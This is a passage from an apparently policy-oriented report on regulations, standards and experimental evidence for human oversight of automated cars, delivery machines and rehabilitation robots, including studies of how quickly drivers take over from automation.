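- The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and alert the supervisor to present or impending danger that requires intervention.
- The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
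- Even these commands may work only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are operating.
- The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself while it follows a supervisor's command. If a supervisor restarts a robot without noticing a child in front of it, the robot should therefore not move. This division of work is sound because the supervisor makes the decisions that can wait, while the machine handles collision avoidance.

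Under the last item in the list, a pavement robot may have to stop halfway across a road if a lost connection makes the supervisory function inactive. The manufacturer would have to address that hazard in its risk assessment. The regulation sets no response time for the supervisor and no limit on the number of machines one supervisor can oversee, although it would be hard to argue that a supervisor had a "complete and accurate view" of twenty robots at once.

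### The standards meant to fill in the details

European standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into requirements an engineer can check. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight. The standards were to include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". Once the EU has cited the finished standard, providers that follow it will get the same kind of legal presumption as medical device manufacturers.

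The Commission's deadline for the standards was 31 August 2025. They were still missing in December, so AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, issued interim guidance. In February 2026 VDE still expected human oversight to be part of EN 18229-1, alongside logging and transparency. Human oversight now has a separate draft, EN 18229-3, which BSI, the British standards body, released for comment on 30 July (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN, its German counterpart, took comments until 7 October.

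The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers more of the practical problems than Article 14 does. It divides oversight measures into three categories:

- **Continuous monitoring**, which resembles the job of a driver supervising driver assistance.
- **Alert-triggered intervention**, which resembles that of a fallback user or remote assistant.
- **Retrospective review**, which comes too late to prevent a collision but could reveal a pattern across a fleet.

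Other headings concern the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The last of these matters for an exoskeleton that can fail within a single step. It would be more realistic for a standard to let the provider conclude that no person could react in time, and then require another safeguard, than to assume that a stop button always helps.

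None of the standard's headings refers to a minimum level of human performance. One covers the competence of reviewers, but only for remote biometric identification. A clause could still set a figure, but a universal one is unlikely because, as BSI notes, the standard is not specific to any sector. Someone who checks job applications and someone who supervises a drone need very different reaction times. Each provider will more likely have to work out a reaction time for its own system and justify it. Once the EU cites the standard under the AI Act, machinery manufacturers may also rely on it until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards.

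The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. The 2025 draft was open for comment until 16 February 2026, and by June it was in the final steps before publication. As guidance, it can recommend good practice for oversight but cannot set a level of human performance that a company must reach.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (April 2024), describes controllability as "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". Under the specification, a controllable system must be able to represent its state to a controller, and must accept and carry out instructions from the controller that change its state. For the handover of control, the specification recommends that designers consider the time and energy it takes and the complexity it adds, and reduce uncertainty on both sides about who is in control.

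This differs from controllability in ISO 26262 and UN Regulation 171, which concerns the chance that harm can be avoided after a hazard arises. A car may meet both conditions in ISO/IEC TS 8200 by displaying its state clearly and yielding to a light pull on the wheel, even if its driver is too inattentive to avoid a crash. The "controller" doesn't have to be a person either, since the definition includes other external agents. The specification has clauses on testing and on levels of controllability, but its two conditions describe the machine and set no measure of human performance.

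The specification defines a safe state as one that does not involve or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Under a strict reading, a drone that loses its radio link is in an unsafe state even if it is flying itself home as planned, because nobody can instruct it. Drone rules treat the same flight as the correct response to a lost link. A manufacturer that cites both the specification and the drone rules in a safety case has to explain which meaning of "safe" it uses.

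### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms, such as the risk scores that help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The research Green reviews suggests that people oversee these algorithms poorly, following bad advice, overriding good advice, and often making the final decision less accurate or less fair.

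Second, Green argues that requiring human oversight anyway makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, blame tends to fall on the front-line worker rather than on the agency or vendor that chose the design. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before adoption.

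Much depends on whether oversight fails because of fixed human limits or because organisations set the job up badly. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the more hopeful view and give four conditions under which oversight can be effective. A coordinator of delivery drones would need:

1. enough causal power, such as a recall command that reaches the drone in time;
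2. suitable access to the facts, including a picture of the airspace as well as a battery reading;
3. self-control, which tiredness or distraction can take away;
4. intentions that fit the role, which a bonus for every completed delivery might undermine.

Article 14 deals mostly with the first two conditions. The third appears only in the clause on automation bias, and the fourth depends on the employer, whom the provider doesn't control. The conditions help explain why a human role fails, but words like "enough" and "suitable" don't set a threshold. Green could accept all four conditions and still object that the law lets companies rely on an overseer without showing that they are met.

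*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* addresses that gap. A checklist is easy to apply, but an overseer can have a stop button, a manual and a training certificate and still miss the fault. Experiments with real overseers give better evidence, but they take more resources, apply to a particular context and may need repeating when the system changes. Other researchers treat oversight as a detection task, in which they can count the faults a person catches and the false alarms that person raises.

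### From decisions about people to machines that move

Green's doubts about human ability also apply to moving machines, often more strongly, because a driver may have two seconds to act where a judge may have an hour with a file. But success is much easier to measure on a road than in a court, where people disagree about what a fair decision is and nobody learns what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided differently. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should not hit a cyclist, and researchers can stage the same hazard for a hundred drivers and count those who brake in time. For these machines, researchers can therefore settle whether people can do the job by testing each role separately.

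The argument about legitimacy also applies here. The mechanism is unusually clear in ISO 26262, where overestimating how easily drivers can control a hazard permits less rigorous engineering. Regulation 171 also keeps the driver responsible throughout, so the driver may be blamed for the resulting weakness. The UK prevents one version of this by refusing to count a closely monitored vehicle as self-driving.

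Other parts of Green's argument apply less well here. In a court or a benefits office, human judgement is valuable in itself because people want someone to hear their circumstances. Emergency braking doesn't need that kind of discretion, so if tests show that drivers react too slowly, engineers can give the task to the machine. Public review of every new braking system would also add little to type approval, although it makes more sense when a city decides whether to allow delivery robots on its pavements.

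Rehabilitation lies somewhere between the two. A machine could take over catching a patient who stumbles if it proved faster. But how hard to push a frightened patient, and when to accept that walking will not return, are decisions about a person, and Green's worry about a therapist who merely approves the software's recommendation applies fully to them.

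## What the standards leave out when the machine learns

Several standards deal specifically with components that engineers train on data. They cover datasets, testing and monitoring in some detail, but give much less attention to the person who relies on a trained component or corrects it. Four questions expose the gaps:

1. Does the machine know when to call for help?
2. What happens to the person when the software changes?
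3. Who governs the person as a teacher, whose corrections become training data?
4. What covers a machine and a person who adapt to each other?

### The standards for trained components

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification from December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in the safety-related systems of production vehicles. According to its introduction, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. ISO instead offers principles for building a safety argument for each project and leaves hazard analysis to other standards.

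UL 4600 covers safety cases for self-driving vehicles. The current edition, the third, added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report for any industry on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The certification company Nemko notes that the report is informative, not mandatory, and lays the ground for a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification is still in preparation, and the comment period on a committee draft of its worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and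 AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. The scope of its guidance part, as described in an ISO/IEC proposal, lists methods, architectures and security threats but does not mention a supervising person.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on machine learning covers all of aviation, including drones. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, sorts AI into levels by its relationship with the user. At Level 1, the AI assists a person. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, as a delivery drone does while a coordinator watches it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

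None of this guidance is binding yet. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA proposed formal specifications for Levels 1 and 2 in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent.

### Whether the machine knows when to call for help

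A trained classifier can be both wrong and certain. It gives each class it knows a raw score, z, and usually converts the scores into shares with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

If a network trained to recognise three traffic signs gives them scores of 8, 2 and 1 for a picture, the first sign gets a share of 99.7 per cent. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, with nothing set aside for "none of these". An advertising board that produces the same scores is therefore classified as the first sign with 99.7 per cent confidence. The figure compares the three signs with one another and does not measure how far the picture is from the training data.

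A detector has to find an object before classifying it, so it can also fail by missing the object entirely. UL Solutions gives the example of a car that does not detect an animal on the road because that kind of animal was missing from its training data. Since the car has not registered an object, it produces no low confidence score to trigger an alert.

This undermines rules that depend on a machine detecting its own limits. The EU requires a fully automated vehicle to stop and warn its operator at the edge of its operating conditions, and the Machinery Regulation requires a robot to alert its supervisor to danger. The ten seconds Regulation 157 gives a driver to take over begin only when the car issues a request, which may never happen if the car fails to detect the hazard.

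A simple model separates the machine's part from the person's. Let p be the chance that the machine asks for help in time, r the chance that the person copes after a request, and u the chance that the person notices and copes without one:

chance of rescue = p × r + (1 − p) × u

Suppose a fallback user is watching a film. The machine issues a timely request for help in 90 per cent of cases (p = 0.90). The user responds successfully to 95 per cent of those requests (r = 0.95), and intervenes successfully in 5 per cent of cases without a timely request (u = 0.05). The chance of rescue is then 86 per cent. Training the user to respond perfectly to every request would raise it only to about 90 per cent, whereas increasing timely requests to 99 per cent of cases would raise it to 94 per cent with the same user. Under driver assistance, u should be much higher because the driver is supposed to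 be watching, but the driver's ability to intervene without a request fades when the system is reliable.

According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify any conditions in which the AI does not meet its safety requirements and report them to the team responsible for the wider system. That team can then add a safeguard, such as a takeover request in heavy rain. This duty covers weaknesses that developers have found. For unfamiliar inputs, ISO's August 2024 draft has an annex with headings on data outside the training distribution and on calibrating confidence, but the annex is informative, so carmakers do not have to follow it. Even a well-calibrated component, one that is right nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence, may do much worse on roads unlike those in its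 tests.

Hawkins illustrates the specification with a component that recognises stop signs. It must correctly detect a sign in 95 per cent of the video frames that show one within 80 metres. It is also tested in synthetic fog, where it should do no worse than a competent human driver. The selected model meets its accuracy target up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. These requirements are far more precise than anything the standards require of the person. But a component that always detected nineteen out of twenty signs and never detected the other would also score about 95 per cent, if each sign stayed in view for equally long. The carmaker must rule this out with a separate limit on missed signs, or show that somebody will notice the sign the component misses.

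*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the carmaker has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the existing standards do not provide that translation for Level 3 cars. A developer can therefore follow the specification without getting a figure for how often the car must recognise that it needs its driver.

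One remedy is a runtime monitor, separate software that checks a component's output against rules while the machine operates. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents such monitors as a way to meet ISO/PAS 8800, because they can keep the output within set limits regardless of what happens inside the network. A monitor might raise an alarm when a pedestrian vanishes between two frames. It would not raise one for an animal that never appeared in the output, unless it had another source of information, such as radar.

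TR 5469's conventional safety function avoids the problem where a simple physical limit is enough. A fixed limit on an exoskeleton's joint speed works whether or not the network recognises an unusual gait. UL 4600 also handles unfamiliar conditions well, but only those that somebody thought to exclude. In an example from UL (2023), a company that excludes snow from its operating conditions must still argue that the vehicle can end its journey safely in unexpected snow by stopping in its lane, and that such stops will be rare enough to be acceptable.

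### What happens to the person when the software changes

Better software can make people worse at supervising it, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Suppose a car drifts out of its lane once every 50 kilometres, and an update reduces this to once every 5,000. A driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year would then make three corrections a year instead of 300. Reaction times that the manufacturer measured before the update, and any controllability class based on them, may no longer apply.

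UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have a certified management system for software updates. For each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects a type-approved system, such as driver assistance under Regulation 171. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. An identification number links the software in the car to its approval.

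When a manufacturer updates a car over the air, it must tell the user what the update is for and whether it changes any of the car's functions. If completing the update takes skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, a person with that skill must be present or in control of the update. Regulation 156 does not require anyone to test whether drivers understand the changes or can still supervise the car. Repeating the tests in Regulation 171 would not show this either, because a car can pass them with an inattentive driver.

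ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management — Part 1* (2025) discusses how to validate the effectiveness of driver monitoring at Level 2, but it provides background information rather than a test that manufacturers must repeat.

**Predetermined change control plans** serve a similar purpose for medical devices in the United States. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For an exoskeleton, the plan might allow the company to retrain the step-timing software on data from more patients, provided that each new version predicts steps at least as accurately as the old one. The company would then not need a new submission before releasing a version that meets this condition.

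Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The law lets the FDA require suitable labelling as the device changes, notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes. FDA guidance also expects manufacturers to plan how they will tell users about updates. Neither the law nor the guidance automatically requires a new test with wearers, companions and therapists when a device is retrained.

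A manufacturer may still have to repeat its usability tests if a change affects a critical task. Whether slightly earlier assistance counts as such a change is debatable. A test on recorded steps measures how well the software predicts the wearer, so it would not show whether the wearer can predict the machine. The FDA can raise this question when it reviews the plan, which may be its last chance before several new versions reach patients.

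Similarly, the EU's AI Act does not count changes to a system that continues to learn after sale as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. These changes therefore do not require a new assessment.

EASA suggests better questions for regulators than those in either scheme. Regulators would ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and how the company will detect misuse and declining performance after deployment. EASA also warns that users may trust a system too much or too little. Regulators could ask the same questions after each significant retraining, but EASA offers them as a guide to early discussions and does not make them conditions for an update.

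### The person as teacher

Some machines learn from people who interrupt and correct them, as in the project on driving and exoskeletons that the US National Science Foundation is funding. A correction that comes too late is dangerous at the time, and it also gives the machine a bad example to learn from.

The standards already cover one group of people who teach the machine, those who label images. In Hawkins's worked example, staff who draw boxes around road signs receive training before they start, particularly on partly hidden signs, and the developer checks a random sample of their work. Hawkins warns that errors become more likely as the team grows and its members develop different practices.

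These controls suit labellers because they follow a written rule, such as that the box must enclose the whole sign, and work from a still picture that somebody else can check later. A driver who grabs the wheel has no such rule or picture. Two good drivers may disagree about whether the car was passing too close to a cyclist, and even with a recording it is hard to decide exactly when each should have intervened. A driver's inaction is also ambiguous. Depending on the learning method, ten minutes without a correction may count as approval, even if the driver was not paying attention.

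California requires manufacturers to train the people who supervise prototypes from the driving seat, and SAE's J3018 and BSI's PAS 1884 give guidance on the same role. These rules and guidelines aim to keep test drives safe by helping to ensure that the driver can stop a collision. They do not set a standard for how consistent the driver's corrections must be before a manufacturer uses them to train the car. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* covers Levels 3 and 4 from design to the period after deployment, but it does not cover safety during development activities.

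UL 4600 requires a safety case to address inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data and field reports, so an assessor could reasonably ask how a company knows that its drivers' corrections were good. But the standard excludes the specifics of training and qualifying people, as well as prototype road tests insofar as their safety argument relies on a human supervisor. EASA's framework includes controls on how companies collect, select and label data, which could cover corrections from drone coordinators. Its summary doesn't specifically address the coordinators' role in teaching the machine.

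In rehabilitation, a therapist's adjustments could become training data for the next version of an exoskeleton. The American training requirement covers whether clinicians can use the device safely, but two therapists who both do so might choose quite different settings. The AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem. For medical devices within its scope, it requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If a therapist accepts the software's suggestions out of habit, for example, the software may treat each acceptance as evidence that the suggestion was right. The Act does not specify how competent or independent the therapist must be.

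### Machine and person adapting to each other

When a person and a machine both adapt, each can behave reasonably while their combined result gets worse. Suppose an exoskeleton supplies whatever share of the effort the patient does not. The patient starts at 60 per cent and, after each session, reduces that share by a tenth of the robot's, so it falls to 56 per cent after the first. It is about 36 per cent after five sessions and only about 6 per cent after nine. The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The patient's gait may still look normal and so pass a test, even though the patient has almost stopped practising.

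Testing the controller alone would not reveal the drift, because the controller is working as intended. The medical standards do not clearly require anyone to keep checking the machine and wearer together. A manufacturer could prevent this particular drift by setting a minimum for the patient's effort, or by showing the therapist how that effort changes over time.

Researchers describe the gap in more general terms. Pfister argues that engineers have yet to integrate people properly into the feedback loops of adaptive machines, partly because people and machines work at different speeds. Pfister also argues that existing advice on human-machine teaming lacks a clear process for writing requirements. These arguments come from a plan for doctoral research, not a review of the rules for particular products. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue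 that frameworks for trustworthy AI were mostly developed for digital systems, and they list continuous learning among the subjects that need reworking for machines with bodies.

Aviation has the simplest approach, as EASA's 2025 proposal would prevent adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. An operator's drones would then fly with a fixed version of the software, and coordinators would have time to get used to it. They would still adapt to it, for instance by checking less after months without trouble, but the software would not be changing at the same time. The restriction is sensible for drones, but it would defeat the purpose of an exoskeleton that has to adjust to a patient as they recover.

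The EU's Machinery Regulation allows machines to change their own behaviour within limits. In their risk assessments, manufacturers must include hazards that could arise from changes they intend and can foresee. Where relevant, such machines must also communicate their planned actions to operators in a form the operators can understand. Among the rules for these three industries, these requirements are probably the closest to a requirement for mutual adaptation, but they do not require anyone to check that operators still understand the machine after its behaviour has changed.

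Fixed limits give some protection in cars. A driver monitor that learned each driver's habits could come to treat longer and longer glances away from the road as normal. Regulation 171's five-second deadline would still apply, however much the monitor and the driver had adapted to each other.

### Whether safety-case rules already cover this

Arguably, none of these problems needs its own rule, because a safety case has to address every significant hazard, whether it comes from an unfamiliar animal, a software update or an inattentive supervisor. The relevant standards also extend well beyond the date of sale. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a lifecycle that includes runtime monitoring and continued adaptation based on data from the road. The specification's table of contents lists periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument,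 and retraining followed by revalidation and reapproval. ISO (2022) added a clause on the operation phase to ISO 21448. The UN's new rules for automated driving take a similar approach. Such rules can cover learning methods invented after the rules were written.

This argument works for a vehicle that never needs a person to rescue it. The company has to show that the vehicle can reach a safe state by itself, and field data should gradually reveal objects that its training missed. The argument also largely works for the changes an update makes to the machine itself. A carmaker that followed ISO/PAS 8800 would have to revisit its evidence about a retrained component, and a good assessor would ask whether the wider safety argument still held.

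UL 4600 falls short where safety depends on a person, and it is unusually explicit about this. In its example, a vehicle hands control to a driver with ten seconds' warning. The standard covers a vehicle that gives less than ten seconds, or a faulty brake pedal that prevents the driver from regaining control. It does not cover whether ten seconds is enough, or whether the person is a qualified driver sitting in the right position. For remote driving, it covers whether the vehicle responds properly to commands, but not whether the arrangement as a whole is safe.

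UL requires companies to identify what people contribute to safety, and allows them to rely on staff qualifications only as far as these provide objective evidence of ability. Both principles are sound. Under them, a company must state, for example, that a remote assistant has to recognise a blocked fire exit, but UL provides no method for proving that the assistant can. The new UN texts on automated driving provide no method either, because they set no requirements for remote assistants.

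A general duty also depends on someone thinking of the problem. Under the same standard, an experienced assessor may ask for a new driver study after a major update, while another may accept evidence that the software has improved.

| Question | Cars | Delivery machines | Rehabilitation robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the machine know when to call for help? | Partly covered. Developers must report known weaknesses under ISO/PAS 8800, but no standard sets a rate for recognising unfamiliar hazards | Partly covered. The Machinery Regulation requires alerts to danger but sets no detection rate; EASA's guidance on drones is not binding | Partly covered. Protective stops and fixed limits can work without AI, but only for hazards that sensors can measure |
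| What happens to the person when the software changes? | The manufacturer must inform the user and check the type approval under Regulation 156, but need not retest drivers | EASA suggests asking whether the human role is realistic; no specific duty to retest supervisors | A US change control plan covers tests of the device; retraining does not automatically require new tests with users |
| Who governs the person as teacher? | Rules and guidance on test drivers cover safe supervision, not the quality of their corrections | EASA covers data labelling in general; nothing specific on supervisors who teach | Therapists train in safe use; the AI Act addresses feedback loops but sets no standard for the teacher |
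| What covers mutual adaptation? | Nothing specific, though fixed warning deadlines limit the drift | EASA's proposal would rule out learning in service for drones; the Machinery Regulation requires evolving robots to communicate their planned actions | IEC 60601-1-10 covers adaptive controllers; nothing clearly requires repeated checks of machine and wearer together |

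## Experiments on people who supervise automation

UN rules for cars assume that a driver can respond to a warning within seconds, and the proposed US drone rules assume that a company can work out how many aircraft one person can manage. Researchers have tested the assumption about drivers on several thousand volunteers, mostly in simulators. There is much less evidence on remote supervisors.

### How quickly drivers take over

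Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 experiments, which had a total of 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

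Much of this range reflects how urgently drivers had to act rather than how fast they were able to. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, so a long takeover time may mean that the driver prepared well. Very short times may indicate danger, since drivers in some experiments braked or steered quickly but hazardously when they had little time.

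Many of the experiments varied one condition at a time, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate the effect of each. Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over, and age had no consistent effect. In a few studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, which supports Regulation 171's requirement for sound or vibration in its stronger warnings. Earlier experiments for NHTSA also favoured signals that drivers could hear or feel.

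The average takeover time is a poor guide to safety, because the drivers who crash are likely to be the slow ones. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. In one experiment they cite, younger drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If these times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one driver in 5,600 would need more than ten seconds, the wait that Regulation 157 normally requires before a car starts its stopping manoeuvre. If they followed a log-normal curve, which is skewed, with the same average and spread, about one in 125 would. If 10,000 cars each requested one takeover a day, about 80 drivers a day would be late on the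 log-normal curve, compared with about two on the bell curve.

The real number could be higher still, because published averages often leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a safe amount of time. In an extreme case, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) studied nine people who napped in a simulated Level 4 car, over 33 drives in all, and then heard an alarm. They took an average of 1.5 minutes to switch off the automation, and the slowest took about 3.5 minutes. They were under no time pressure and could probably have been quicker, but somebody in that state seems unlikely to be able to serve as a fallback user with ten seconds' notice.

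Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have some time to spare but get worse when they have too much, partly because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will take and add a buffer. This is promising, but a prediction that is right on average would still leave the slowest drivers too little time unless the buffer covered them.

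*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations beyond their abilities. On average, one issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Both figures are shorter than the fastest average in the 2019 meta-analysis, so a driver who relied on the request would almost certainly be too late.

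### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A driver can take hold of the wheel well before understanding what is happening. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a fixed simulator. Some drove by hand, some monitored the automation, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway at 120 km/h. The table shows how long 90 per cent of highly distracted drivers took to reach each stage after a takeover request.

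| Stage | Time after the request | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 m |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 m |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds | 233–267 m |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 m |

After ten seconds, most of these drivers were in control of the car, but some had not yet checked what was behind them or how fast they were going. Glances are an imperfect measure of understanding, because a driver can look in a mirror without noticing a motorcycle.

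Studies on public roads suggest the same. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), thirty people each received four takeover requests, after five or six minutes of automated driving. *Driver visual attention before and after take-over requests* (2022) concluded that people may take control before they are aware of their surroundings or of a threat. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2022 study for the finding that drivers' attention to the road ahead can take at least 15 seconds to return to its level in normal manual driving.

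Simulator and road results agree less well on how quickly drivers first respond. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 real takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly a commuter reading email would respond. Researchers also define response time differently. Some measure until a hand touches the wheel, and others until the wheel has turned by two degrees.

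Takeover speed may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 people used the controls of a surgical robot to take over a simulated car in four emergencies. The number of collisions did not correlate with their takeover times but partially correlated with their scores for situation awareness. A study this small could easily miss a real effect of speed, but it suggests that a requirement to respond within a set number of seconds could pass a driver who takes over promptly and then crashes.

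Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran a Wizard-of-Oz study with eight professional driving assessors in real traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a concealed human driver imitated a Level 3 system. The assessors knew that they did not have to watch the road, but they generally kept watching it. When they received a takeover request, they wanted to know why. The Tetris players in the simulator seemed to behave very differently, but researchers had given them a game designed to absorb them. The assessors were also experts trying an unfamiliar system for a short time, so their caution may not last and other drivers may not share it.

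### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

With driver assistance, the car may not issue a takeover request, so the driver must notice the hazard and realise that the car will not deal with it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses how 76 people responded to this situation on a test track near Gothenburg. They heard or read that the car might not react to objects in its lane, then supervised it for 30 uneventful minutes at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

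Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds, so inattention at the last moment does not explain the crashes. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and almost half never steered. They seem to have been waiting for the car to act. All 21 said they had trusted the automation to handle the situation, while none of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

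Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to the crash rate. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed (30 per cent), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26 per cent). But with groups this small, the true difference could be more than 15 percentage points in either direction.

Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) got a different result when they made a car drift out of its lane without warning. Drivers with their hands on the wheel took an average of 3.7 seconds to start steering, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the line.

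The findings probably conflict because the two failures require different responses from the driver. Someone holding the wheel may feel a drift and correct it almost by reflex, whereas avoiding a stationary object depends on realising that the car will not brake. Pipkorn and colleagues themselves suggest that hands on the wheel may help when a car steers abruptly in the wrong direction. Both sides in the dispute over hands-off driving can therefore cite good evidence, but a study of one kind of failure cannot settle the question for the other.

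Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 people in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Participants travelled through a town at 30 mph, either driving by hand or supervising the car with their hands off the wheel. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when they first looked at pedestrians and oncoming cars. They generally looked just as early when the car was driving itself, but began to brake or steer between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds later. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres in one second.

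The drivers in Leeds knew that the system could not detect hazards. Owners of a capable commercial system have some reason to expect it to brake, so they might wait even longer. The experiment had no group that supervised with their hands on the wheel, so the delay may come from the automation itself rather than from having their hands off the wheel.

Each drive in Leeds lasted only about nine minutes. Lee and colleagues describe a 40-minute simulator study by Greenlee and co-workers, in which drivers pressed a button when they noticed a hazard. Level 2 and manual drivers did about equally well overall, but the Level 2 drivers got worse faster. They became more likely to raise false alarms and less able to tell hazards from harmless events. This fits the half-hour limit on sustained attention that Bainbridge described, although pressing a button is easier than deciding to override a car.

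### Whether warnings restore engagement

The drivers in Gothenburg received reminders if they looked away for too long or too often. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), the original report on those experiments, shows that the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. But 28 per cent of the 76 drivers crashed, although most had received detailed classroom training on the system's limits. The reminders did not correct the drivers' belief that the car would act. Regulation 171 tests for the same outward signs of attention.

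A driver's behaviour over a whole journey may reveal more than a single glance. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined 54 of the Gothenburg drivers and found three patterns associated with crashing: looking at the road less often, staring too fixedly at it, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common, occurring in 70 per cent of those who crashed. A driver monitor could record how quickly someone responds to each reminder as well as whether they respond in time. But an algorithm developed on 54 people would need testing on many others before a car used it to decide who may keep using driver assistance.

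Warnings about a hazard seem to help more than reminders to look at the road. In related track experiments, no driver crashed when an automated car issued a takeover request before the same event. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* tested 72 drivers in simulated Level 3 cars. The probability of a collision was 6 per cent with a timely warning and up to 52 per cent without one.

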